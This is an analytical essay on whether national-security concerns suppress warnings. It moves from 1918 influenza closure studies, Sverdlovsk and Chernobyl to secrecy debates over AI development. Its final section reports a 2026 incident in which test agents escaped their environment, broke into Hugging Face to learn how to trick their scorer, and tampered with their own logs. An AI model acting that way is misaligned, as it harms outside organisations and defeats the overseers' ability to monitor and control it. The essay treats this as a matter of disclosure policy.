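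Barry wondered whether these errors would make the main result statistically insignificant. Anyone can check this from the table of cities that Markel and colleagues published. Leaving out New York and Chicago lowers the correlation between response time and total deaths only from 0.37 to about 0.33, which is still significant. But Barry argues that both cities responded slowly or not at all and still had few deaths. Moving Chicago to 19 days after the threshold and New York to last place lowers the correlation to about 0.25, which is not significant by the usual standard. This treats New York harshly, since it did stagger business hours and close some unsanitary theatres, but it shows that the link between speed and total deaths depends partly on how researchers classify two cities.

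### Barro's finding on peak and total deaths

Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, added Atlanta and Detroit to Markel's data and tried to correct for reverse causation. Officials may keep a city closed longer because many people are dying, which would make closures look less useful than they were. Barro needed a factor that affected deaths only through closures, and chose distance from Boston. The second wave had spread from Boston, so cities further away had more time to prepare and kept their measures longer.

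Barro found that longer closures clearly lowered deaths in the peak week relative to the average week, but their effect on total deaths was small and statistically insignificant. He suggests that cities may have reopened too soon, since school closures and gathering bans each lasted only about 36 days on average, or that closures may only have postponed deaths. As evidence for the first explanation, he cites Australia, which kept influenza out during 1918 with a strict quarantine of ships. When the disease arrived in 1919, it killed about 0.3 percent of the population, compared with an average of 1.4 percent in 48 countries. But an American city could not control its railways and roads the way Australia controlled its ports.

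Barro's best estimate is that 47 extra days of measures, counted separately by type, reduced total deaths by about 8 percent. That is not far below the bottom of Bootsma and Ferguson's range, but it is statistically insignificant because a sample of 45 cities is too small to distinguish an effect of that size reliably from zero. Barro also warns that distance from Boston may be too weak a predictor for his estimate of total deaths to be reliable.

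A bigger problem with using Barro's result to judge the effect of delay is that distance from Boston predicts how long cities stayed closed but is a poor predictor of how quickly they acted. Barro included response time in some of his calculations. In the simplest version, slower cities had significantly more deaths, but that result disappeared when he tried to separate cause from effect. His study is therefore better evidence about the length of closures than about their timing.

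He also tested Barry's objection by assuming that New York had no quarantine, and his main results barely changed. This test cannot support the correlation Barry criticized, because that correlation concerned how quickly cities acted.

### Other differences between the cities

When influenza arrived may have affected both closures and deaths. In *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2022) read newspapers from the time to learn why some cities acted faster than others. They found that an important reason was how much information local officials had, which depended on geography because influenza moved from east to west. This makes the comparison between cities somewhat fairer, since some acted early because of their location, not because they were better run.

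But cities that influenza reached late might have done better anyway, for instance if the virus had become less deadly by then, although regional death rates do not fit this explanation very well. Excess deaths per 100,000 were 555 in the East, 413 in the Midwest and South, and 529 in the West, where the epidemic arrived last. The high rate in the West also fits poorly with the case for closures, because Western cities had kept some of the longest closures in the country.

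Comparing neighbouring cities is one way around the problem. Minneapolis and St. Paul, which face each other across the Mississippi, both recorded their first cases on 21 September. Minneapolis took its first measures on 12 October and lost 267 people per 100,000. St. Paul took its first measures on 6 November and lost 413 per 100,000. Markel's team treat St. Paul as an exception to their findings, because its death rate was below average despite the slowest response of all. The comparison with Minneapolis, however, seems to support their findings. This is only one pair, and the two cities may have differed in other ways.

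Immunity from the first wave could also have protected some cities. Barry suggests it was one reason for the low death rates in New York and Chicago. Neither Markel's team nor Barro found that cities with more deaths in the spring had fewer in the autumn. This is weak evidence against Barry's suggestion, because the first wave was so mild that it could have infected much of a city without causing many deaths.

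Pollution, poverty and poor housing are probably more important. Bootsma and Ferguson found that cities with high death rates in 1917 tended to have more excess deaths in 1918, and Barro found much the same using deaths from influenza and pneumonia between 1910 and 1916. Some cities were evidently dangerous places to have a lung infection in any year. Pittsburgh took its first measures only a day after Philadelphia and had the highest death rate of the 43 cities. Higgins suspects that coal smoke had damaged people's lungs there. Markel's team found no relationship between deaths and population size, density, age or sex, but those checks did not cover smoke or poverty.

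Chapelle (2020), in *The medium-term impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*, compared death rates in 43 cities over several years and suggests that long closures may have led to more deaths in later years by leaving people with less immunity. If he is right, a death total that stops in February 1919 makes long closures look better than they were. But Markel's team found no tendency for cities with a mild autumn wave to suffer more in early 1919, or for cities with a mild wave in early 1919 to suffer more in early 1920.

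Philadelphia and St. Louis became popular examples again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jalali, Peterson and Galbadage (2020), in *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, found that California, Florida and Texas had avoided a large first wave but had record numbers of new cases by the end of June 2020. They suggest that inequality and poor compliance were among the reasons. The two viruses are too different for this to be strong evidence about 1918, but it is consistent with the idea that early measures postpone many infections without preventing them.

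### The parade and the newspapers

All these studies measure when cities closed but not why some closed late. Philadelphia's response time would be eight days whether the cause was Krusen's mistaken diagnosis, pressure from the bond drive or the silence of newspaper editors. The 10 to 30 percent reduction in deaths is therefore not an estimate of the deaths censorship caused.

None of them isolates the effect of the Liberty Loan parade either. Gathering bans in 1918 mostly covered indoor places, and Markel and colleagues note that cities did not always cancel outdoor events such as bond parades, so a city could count as having banned gatherings and still have held a parade. Higgins infers the parade's effect from how fast Philadelphia's death rate rose afterwards, but nobody knows how fast it would have risen without the parade. If the parade doubled the number of infected people in the city,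 it moved the epidemic forward by three to five days. That would have worsened the crisis in the hospitals and morgues but might have had a much smaller effect on the final number of deaths.

Rain could help to separate the effect of a parade on deaths from other influences. Many towns planned loan parades for 28 September, and bad weather presumably kept the crowds small in some of them. Since the rain was unrelated to how much influenza a town had, researchers could compare the wet towns with the dry ones. They would need daily deaths, because most people who caught a fatal infection at a parade would have died about ten days to two weeks later. *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, by Buckles, Coleman and Price, uses digitised death certificates from cities in Ohio and Massachusetts that give the place, date and cause of each death. Similar records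 from Pennsylvania would suit this comparison. The main difficulty is that few towns had much influenza by 28 September, so there might be too few useful cases.

The effect of newspaper coverage would be harder to measure, though there are good reasons to think it mattered. According to the Influenza Encyclopedia, Max Starkloff followed the news from Boston and began preparing St. Louis before influenza arrived. If people also avoided each other when they learned of deaths, as Bootsma and Ferguson believe, missing news could have led to more deaths even where officials were well informed. But simply comparing cities with more and less coverage would be misleading, since newspapers write more about a disease when it is killing more of their readers.

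To estimate the effect of reduced coverage, researchers would need something that cut coverage without affecting the disease. Major war news might have done this. Germany's request for an armistice in early October must have pushed influenza off many front pages. The news reached some cities just as their first patients were falling ill, and others a week or two before that. Researchers could use streetcar fares and theatre takings to check whether people in the first group of cities were slower to stay at home, and closure dates to check whether officials there were slower to act.

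Even that would measure the effect of missing news in general. To measure the effect of censorship, researchers would need to compare a place where an authority ordered a newspaper to stop reporting deaths with a similar place where newspapers kept reporting them. Milan is the most promising candidate, if somebody can find the order that reportedly stopped *Corriere della Sera* from printing the city's daily deaths. No American city can provide such a test unless a comparable order is found.

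## Whether national security silences warnings: later cases and arguments

The 1918 epidemic alone cannot establish that governments fearing for their survival silence people who warn of other dangers, though writers often draw that lesson from it. Officials also suppress bad news in peacetime, out of embarrassment or disbelief, and a war can make a government more interested in a disease. The lesson holds only if concern for national security stops warnings that would otherwise have got through.

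### The chain of a warning

A warning saves people only if someone recognises the danger and tells a superior, an official or editor publishes the news, someone in authority decides to act, and members of the public change their behaviour.

National security can interfere with a warning at each point. A doctor who sees a strange pneumonia won't suspect a weapons laboratory if its existence is secret. If he does suspect it, he may keep quiet because his superiors treat bad news as disloyalty. A censor may cut the story because an enemy could read it. A leader who knows everything may still put the war first, as President Wilson did when he let the troopships sail. And people may ignore a true warning because the officials giving it have misled them before.

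These losses multiply. Suppose a warning has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of the five points. It passes all five about 33 percent of the time. If secrecy lowers each chance to 70 percent, that falls to about 17 percent. Mild pressure on everybody could therefore halve the number of useful warnings that get through without anyone issuing a ban, and historians would find very little evidence of it.

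Warnings also fail at the same points for reasons unrelated to national security. Loring Miner's report from Kansas reached the US Public Health Service early in 1918 and seems to have led to no action, but there is no sign that anyone suppressed it for the sake of the war.

### Securitisation theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that an issue becomes a security matter when somebody presents it as a threat to the existence of something valued, such as a state, and the audience accepts this as a reason to break the normal rules of politics. They call this securitisation. If the audience is not convinced, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". The normal rules include disclosure and debate, so people who could usually demand an answer may lose the right to one. The three generally regard securitisation as a failure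 of ordinary politics but accept that it can win attention for a neglected problem.

According to the theory, whether security silences warnings depends on what people accept as the threat. In 1918 that was the enemy, and influenza had to compete with the war for doctors, trains and front pages. A government that treated influenza as the threat might have funded the same doctors and listened to them.

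The theory is hard to test under censorship because audience acceptance is central to it, and people who face prison for objecting may only appear to accept what they are told.

### The case for silence

A general who learns that half the opposing division is sick may attack that week. The risk of helping the enemy is a good reason to hide the number of sick men in a particular unit or the date a ship sails, but a much weaker reason to hide deaths in a city far from the front, especially when the enemy has the same disease and can guess that it has spread there.

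Alarm can also do harm, because closing a city costs people their wages. Balinska and Rizzo found that some observers of the 1918 measures thought the damage to trade and employment might have outweighed the benefit. An official with weak evidence therefore has a reason to wait. But officials in 1918 more often said that fear itself was dangerous. The magazine *Literary Digest* likewise told its readers, "Fear is our first enemy" (quoted in Barry's Institute of Medicine chapter).

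The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who spent much of his career studying whether people really panic, defined panic in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without considering others or whether fleeing makes sense. He found that it was rare in disasters and occurred only when people believed that they might be trapped, that they were powerless and that nobody would help them. Later researchers repeatedly found that most disaster survivors look after their families and neighbours. If Quarantelli was right about the conditions, withholding information could make panic more likely, since people who are told nothing have more reason to feel helpless and alone.

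Most of this research concerned fires, explosions and tornadoes rather than epidemics, in which helping a neighbour can mean catching the disease. Balinska and Rizzo report that historians have documented widespread panic in Australia and the United States in 1918, and that some Americans "systematically" abandoned the sick. The Red Cross reported that people in rural Kentucky were starving because their healthy neighbours were too "panic stricken" to go near them.

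Quarantelli might not have called this panic, because keeping away from a contagious house is a sensible way to avoid infection. But it was disastrous for the people inside. His research is therefore a good answer to officials who fear a stampeding mob, but only a partial answer to those who worry that frightened people will stop helping each other. Even so, withholding news would not have helped the families in Kentucky get food, because their neighbours could already see that they were sick. The neighbours needed to know how to leave food at the door safely.

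### What a reassurance is worth

Barry argues that false comfort destroyed trust in 1918. A short calculation shows how reassurance can lose its value even if it angers nobody.

Suppose that one in ten rumours of danger is true. A health office denies every false rumour, but to keep up morale it also denies 95 percent of the true ones. Out of 1,000 rumours, it will deny 900 false ones and 95 true ones. Someone who hears a denial should therefore put the chance of danger at 95 in 995, or about 9.5 percent. The chance was 10 percent before the denial, so the denial gives almost no information.

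Now suppose the office is more candid and denies only 10 percent of true rumours. It will deny the same 900 false rumours but only 10 true ones, so the chance of danger after a denial falls to 10 in 910, or about 1.1 percent. In general, if the office denies a share *q* of true rumours, the chance of danger after a denial is 0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

Only the candid office can calm people when there is nothing to fear, which is 90 percent of the time. The other office's habit of trying to prevent alarm would cause more of it. If parents keep their children at home whenever they think the risk is above 5 percent, they will do so after every rumour that office denies, including all 900 false ones.

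But this works only if people know the office's record. An official who lies for the first time benefits because the public still believes the office is candid, and he may have changed jobs by the time people find out. False reassurance is therefore tempting even to an official who understands the arithmetic.

The calculation also applies to honest mistakes. A sincere health officer in 1918, with no test for influenza, might have reassured people in most of the dangerous cases, and his reassurance would then have been no better evidence of safety than a liar's.

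### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release, 1979

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it. The wind carried the spores south over a residential district and a ceramics factory, and livestock died in villages up to 50 kilometres away.

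Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, 66 of whom died. Local medical officials told them that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to work from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and a list the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They mapped where the patients had been during the day and found that nearly all the locations lay in a strip about four kilometres long, running downwind from the compound.

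The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 that banned biological weapons. Through the 1980s, its officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat and sick animals.

Officials still warned people about anthrax. Newspapers and posters told residents to avoid uninspected meat, and officials burned meat they seized at checkpoints. From mid-April, in the district where most of the patients lived and worked, clinics vaccinated about 80 percent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The public therefore learned what the disease was and roughly where it was occurring, but was given the wrong cause.

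Blaming the wrong cause probably led to avoidable deaths. Medical teams gave the antibiotic tetracycline to patients' households, although anthrax does not spread from person to person. Meselson and colleagues mention no such distribution at the ceramics factory, where 18 of the patients worked. The fatal cases most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and one began after 43 days, so there was time to treat many people before they became ill. Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 41 of the 66 deaths in the team's table came after that day. With an honest account of the leak and the wind, doctors would have known who needed the drug. Nobody can say how many of the 41 they could have saved, partly because nobody has established when the compound's staff realised what had happened.

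The warning may have stopped very early, between the soldiers who knew about the leak and the doctors treating its victims. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that even Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, believed the military and the KGB had lied to him. But Yeltsin also said he had gone to the head of the KGB about the weapons work when he learned of it. When asked in 1992 why he had kept quiet for so long, he said nobody had asked him.

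Secrecy worked less well against the Americans. Rumours of an accident reached US intelligence by October 1979. Analysts re-examined satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In about 1980, a CIA memorandum called a release of anthrax spores the most logical explanation.

The Soviet Union did keep outsiders from proving what had caused the outbreak. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, said in 1988 that the meat story was "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He concluded otherwise only after going there in 1992 and 1993. The secrecy helped the Soviet Union deny that it had broken a treaty, but it did not hide a weakness that an enemy could attack. It also encouraged exaggeration, and the first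 reports in the émigré press put the deaths in the thousands.

Sverdlovsk is strong evidence for the general claim. The secret was military, and the people who kept it had information that doctors needed.

### The Kyiv May Day parade, 1986

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, a civilian power station north of Kyiv. Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next day and published their first information about the accident on the 28th. *Political Fallout* (Geist, 2014) reports that radiation in Kyiv began rising sharply on 30 April. The city held its usual workers' parade on 1 May.

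The parade resembles Philadelphia's, but there was no war and no bond quota to meet. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union at the time, said in a 2006 interview that the authorities did not cancel the parades in Kyiv and Minsk because they still lacked full information about the disaster and feared "a terrible panic" in a city of several million people. He admitted this was a grave mistake.

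Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, who led the party in Ukraine, reportedly wanted to cancel the parade. His daughter said in an interview, reported by Window on Eurasia (2010), that he warned Gorbachev about the radiation and that Gorbachev threatened to expel him from the party. His wife gave a similar account, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Chornobyl*. Both women had reason to defend him, and Gorbachev mentioned no threat in 2006. The daughter also said that Shcherbytsky left his grandsons at home, but Euromaidan Press (2021) says he brought his grandchildren to the parade.

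Written records may never show who gave the order. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a Ukrainian parliamentary commission's finding that the republic's Politburo, its highest party body, had met without keeping minutes in April and May 1986.

*Background Radiation in the Institute of Atomic Research of the Ukr. SSR* (1986), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, graphs gamma radiation at the Kyiv institute from 30 April to 2 May. The graph continues past the May Day parade, so it does not show which officials, if any, had seen the readings beforehand.

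Some of the information that reached Moscow was wrong from the beginning because of bad instruments, without anyone having to hide anything. The working meters at the power station could not read above 1,000 microroentgens an hour, and the KGB reported that number as the maximum level at the site of the accident. Geist puts the true level about 10,000 times higher.

Geist also found that the Soviet civil defence organisation urged the government to inform people and move them quickly, but the Communist Party and the KGB were more worried about their own legitimacy. Whether this counts as a national security concern is debatable. A party that identified itself with the state may have seen a loss of legitimacy as a threat to the state's survival, and securitisation theory allows for that framing. But if every threat to a ruling party's reputation counts, almost any government cover-up supports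 the claim that security silences warnings, and no case could count against it. Kyiv is better evidence that officials fear panic and embarrassment even when no enemy is involved.

Chernobyl is also useful evidence about panic. Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of *Pravda*, was in the area from 4 to 9 May and then wrote to the party's Central Committee. In the letter, translated by the National Security Archive, he blamed the panic in Kyiv mainly on a lack of information, especially about radiation levels in the city. Television showed dance groups, and people learned that the leaders' families were leaving. The queue at the party's ticket office was a thousand people long.

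Gubarev described one exception, a regional party secretary named Revenko who kept local officials and ordinary party members informed. Gubarev thought there was much less panic in Revenko's region than in Kyiv. The two neighbouring places faced the same accident in the same week, and Barry's argument about 1918 lacks this kind of comparison. However, this is one journalist's impression, and people outside Kyiv may have been calmer for other reasons.

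Gubarev wanted reassurance as well as candour. He wanted a leader to say on television that children's health was not in danger, which nobody could honestly have promised that week.

The official silence allowed foreign reports to spread. On 30 April, the *New York Times* carried a news agency's claim that more than 2,000 people might have died. Party reports cited by Geist show that many Soviet citizens believed such accounts. On 8 May, a circular told party propagandists that the population was being "promptly and fully informed" and instructed them to destroy the circular after reading it.

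In *The Lasting Effects of the Post-Chernobyl Parade*, an opinion piece about the parade in Kharkiv, Golinkin (2016) argues that holding it destroyed people's trust in their leaders. The parade may well have contributed, but Gorbachev also waited until 14 May to speak about the accident on television, and the effects of the two would be hard to separate.

### The US Army's influenza vaccine, 1941 to 1945

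During the Second World War, the US Army's interest in influenza drew attention to the disease. In January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the war, the Army set up a board to investigate influenza and other epidemics among its troops. The memory of 1918 was an important reason. The virologist Thomas Francis led the board's influenza commission, and Jonas Salk, who later developed a polio vaccine, worked with him.

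In the autumn of 1943, the commission tested a vaccine on about 12,500 men in Army training units at universities. Roughly half received the vaccine and the rest an inactive injection. Influenza broke out soon afterwards, and about 2 percent of the vaccinated men fell ill, compared with about 7 percent of the others. The commission published these results during the war, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in April 1944. The Army began vaccinating all its troops in 1945, and civilians benefited from the same research. In 1947 the vaccine largely failed because the virus had changed.

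In both wars, the Army's basic concern was keeping enough men fit to fight. In 1918, stopping influenza would have meant delaying ships that commanders wanted in France. In 1943, a vaccine could give them more fit soldiers with hardly any delay, so doctors who wanted to protect soldiers from influenza were helping the war effort, and nobody had a military reason to silence them.

This counts against any general rule that military interest suppresses health research. It is weaker evidence about whether military interest suppresses bad news, since the commission was reporting a success. A better test would be a wartime paper reporting that influenza had put a large part of a named division out of action.

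### 1918 as a lesson for pandemic planners

At the workshop behind the Institute of Medicine's 2005 volume, Barry drew on his history to give pandemic planners practical advice. He told them that keeping credibility was crucial in any crisis and that false reassurance was the worst thing officials could give. He speculated that withholding too much information was almost as bad, because people would assume that officials knew more than they said. If an office goes quiet only when there is danger, people will learn to treat its silence as a warning, but they won't learn from it what to do.

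President George W. Bush read Barry's book in the summer of 2005, according to his adviser Fran Townsend, and asked for a national plan. The Homeland Security Council published one that November, so the American government prepared for influenza partly by treating it as a security threat. The same year, the World Health Organization issued outbreak communication guidelines that advised officials to announce outbreaks early and put public trust first.

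In a 2009 review of research on past epidemics, Balinska and Rizzo also called for transparent communication. Some of their evidence comes from SARS, a deadly respiratory disease that spread in 2003. Taiwan quarantined about 150,000 people, and laboratories later confirmed SARS in only 24 of them. Of 129 quarantined people who answered an online survey, 68 percent understood the reasons for the quarantine, but only 30 percent felt adequately informed. Many did not fully follow the rules. The survey was small and voluntary, but it suggests that officials can be open about a danger and still tell people too little about what they are expected to do.

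The fear of panic persisted despite the new advice. In March 2020, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing down the coronavirus "because I don't want to create a panic".

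## Warnings about AI under rivalry between states, 2018 to 2026

If a company finds that its newest artificial intelligence (AI) system has learned to switch off the software that monitors it, other developers need to know, because their systems may do the same. But a government racing China to build AI may prefer the company to keep quiet. Chinese developers might learn something from the details, and public alarm at home might lead to laws that slow the American project. The government would then see news of the failure as useful to a rival, much as generals in 1918 saw the number of sick soldiers.

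By late 2026 this was still mostly a prediction. AI companies had several serious failures that year, and some took weeks or months to become public, but the known reasons for the delays had little to do with China.

### The idea of an AI race

Warnings about AI under rivalry between states grew out of an older worry about racing to develop it. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that competition between companies and states could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could raise the risk of conflict. They thought that even talking about a race was risky, whether or not one was under way.

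Such talk can weaken a warning even if no Chinese competitor is close behind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument, but it does show businesses with money at stake using national security to argue against regulation. This makes it hard to tell whether their motive is security or profit.

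### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for secrecy in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought American companies might soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task, and that China would steal it. He wanted to protect the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system, and the methods for producing them. He estimated that the methods alone could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

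Aschenbrenner also thought secrecy would make AI safer by protecting the American lead. In his view, the United States could take the time to get safety right if it was one or two years ahead, but would have to rush if it was only one or two months ahead. He accepted that strict security might slow American research by 10 percent, because without it the country would lose its whole lead to spies.

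Aschenbrenner takes his historical example from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably be used in a chain reaction, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would not work, so the German project turned to heavy water. Fermi's result would have corrected this mistake, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed the project.

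This is a good argument for hiding a discovery, but it applies poorly to failures. Szilard wanted the German project to fail, whereas an American government should not want a Chinese AI system to escape its developers' control if that system could do damage outside China. The government would have a reason to warn China about a dangerous training method, even if the warning saved Chinese researchers some time.

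Aschenbrenner's essay is about protecting model weights and research methods, and he doesn't ask anyone to hide safety failures. But the security he wanted would make failures harder to report. Researchers would work in sealed rooms under constant monitoring, each knowing only part of the project, and would have less freedom to leave. He listed the power to threaten leakers with prison as one advantage of involving the government. An employee who wanted to warn outsiders about a failure would probably have to describe the secret system that had failed.

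In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also wanted governments to treat AI as a matter of national security. Alexandr Wang had promoted the race with China for years, according to Transformer, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Even so, the three opposed a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. They argued that satellites would easily spot the site and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

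"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expected states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatened to dominate them or to get out of control. Spies might corrupt the training data, hackers might attack the cooling systems, and in an extreme case missiles might hit the data centres. The paper called this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

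If they are right, a government has another reason to hide a failure, because a rival that hears of it may attack. Hendrycks and colleagues instead emphasise that a state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, and that a state that accepts inspections lowers its risk of being attacked by mistake. They suggest that AI inspectors could report whether a site followed the rules without revealing any secrets. But Washington and Beijing could inspect each other's data centres for years without telling the public in either country anything.

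### The case against secret development

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. China might then know about failures that Americans never hear about. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made this point central to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

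Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was safe. Company leaders and a few officials would then decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously.

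He also predicted that the company would tell the president about its secret project. A president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. But if the company had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" Nobody would then need to censor the warning, because the president would already have a reason to dismiss it.

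Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he feared that announcements would make competitors race harder. He changed his mind when he came to believe that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. He would still keep the weights from terrorists, but he wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, at least ten thousand outside researchers to be able to test them, and employees to be free to criticise the company's safety claims online without asking permission.

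He admits he isn't confident about all this. If he is wrong about racing, announcing a new capability could speed up a competitor and leave less time for safety research. That objection would be weaker against disclosing failures, because news of a failure seems as likely to make a competitor hesitate as to speed it up.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broader objection that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival helps to create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner says he is only describing. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with the existential threats of the twentieth century because they treated them as threats to the nation instead of to humanity. In terms of securitisation theory, it matters who is supposed to be in danger, because a government has far more reason to tell its rival about a danger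 to everyone than about a weakness of its own.

A secret project could also try to protect internal warnings. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that staff report at regular intervals, whenever they pass a set amount of computing power, and whenever they find a worrying capability. They would also have a formal way to dissent, protection for whistleblowers, and the power to trigger an emergency pause. The pause may be the most important, since in 1918 the Army's acting surgeon general could advise his superiors against sending infected units to France but had no power to stop the ships.

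### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) on difficult hacking problems. The agents broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the program scoring them.

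Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* is the source for the report to law enforcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Activities leading up to the breach begin |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
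| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 29 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

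OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after finding the evidence. Finding it had taken a week because the company's monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. This is more like the mistake of the doctors at Camp Devens who first diagnosed influenza as meningitis than like a censor cutting a story.

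According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Forlini's chronology does not include OpenAI notifying a government agency, though the company may have done so.

OpenAI gave a security reason for disclosure in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, saying that it was publishing early findings "to help defenders understand what happened". It may also have had little choice, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the authorities, who might have traced it.

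It helped that two companies held evidence about the break-in. If OpenAI's agents had attacked only OpenAI's own systems, the public would have had one account at most. The companies' first accounts differed. OpenAI said its agents had used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said they had got in through a malicious dataset. METR later described an agent that found credentials and then designed such a dataset, so both accounts seem to have been partly right.

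OpenAI's August report left out the instructions the company had given the agents, and Forlini got no reply when she asked about them. METR and Redwood, the outside investigators, agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the quality of its own investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, complained that their report hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

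A company that expects lawsuits and official inquiries has obvious reasons to set such limits, and these accounts contain no mention of OpenAI citing national security. OpenAI would probably have wanted the same limits even if China had no AI industry.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thought that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also wondered why nobody was charging OpenAI under the computer fraud laws. Rivalry could therefore distort warnings without silencing them, if a government treats a rival's failure as an attack and its own company's as an accident. American newspapers did something similar in the summer of 1918, when they covered influenza mainly as a German problem.

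### Incidents that came out later

On 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's first statement, Reuters reported that one of OpenAI's agents had also compromised a customer of another company, Modal. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cites this report and argues that AI companies largely decide for themselves what information reaches officials and outside researchers.

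Another case took longer to emerge. Autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May, but the public learned of OpenAI's connection to it more than three months later, in early September, again from Reuters. Mission Local's account of the case does not explain the delay. OpenAI may have kept quiet out of embarrassment or on legal advice, or may not have noticed what its agents had done. Attributing the delay to rivalry with China would require some evidence that the company or the government had considered what China might learn.

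After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta publicised incidents in which their own AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. This suggests that companies in a race do not always hide their failures. Perhaps OpenAI's embarrassment prompted them to search their own records, or made it riskier to hide incidents.

### What the law makes companies report

California already had a law on AI incidents, but it did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office,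 told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), helps explain why. An AI system that escapes its developer's control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The law also covers a system that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. This provision comes closest to describing the July attack, because the agents tampered with the logs of their own actions. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that the attack met the first condition because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, but the second would be harder to prove.

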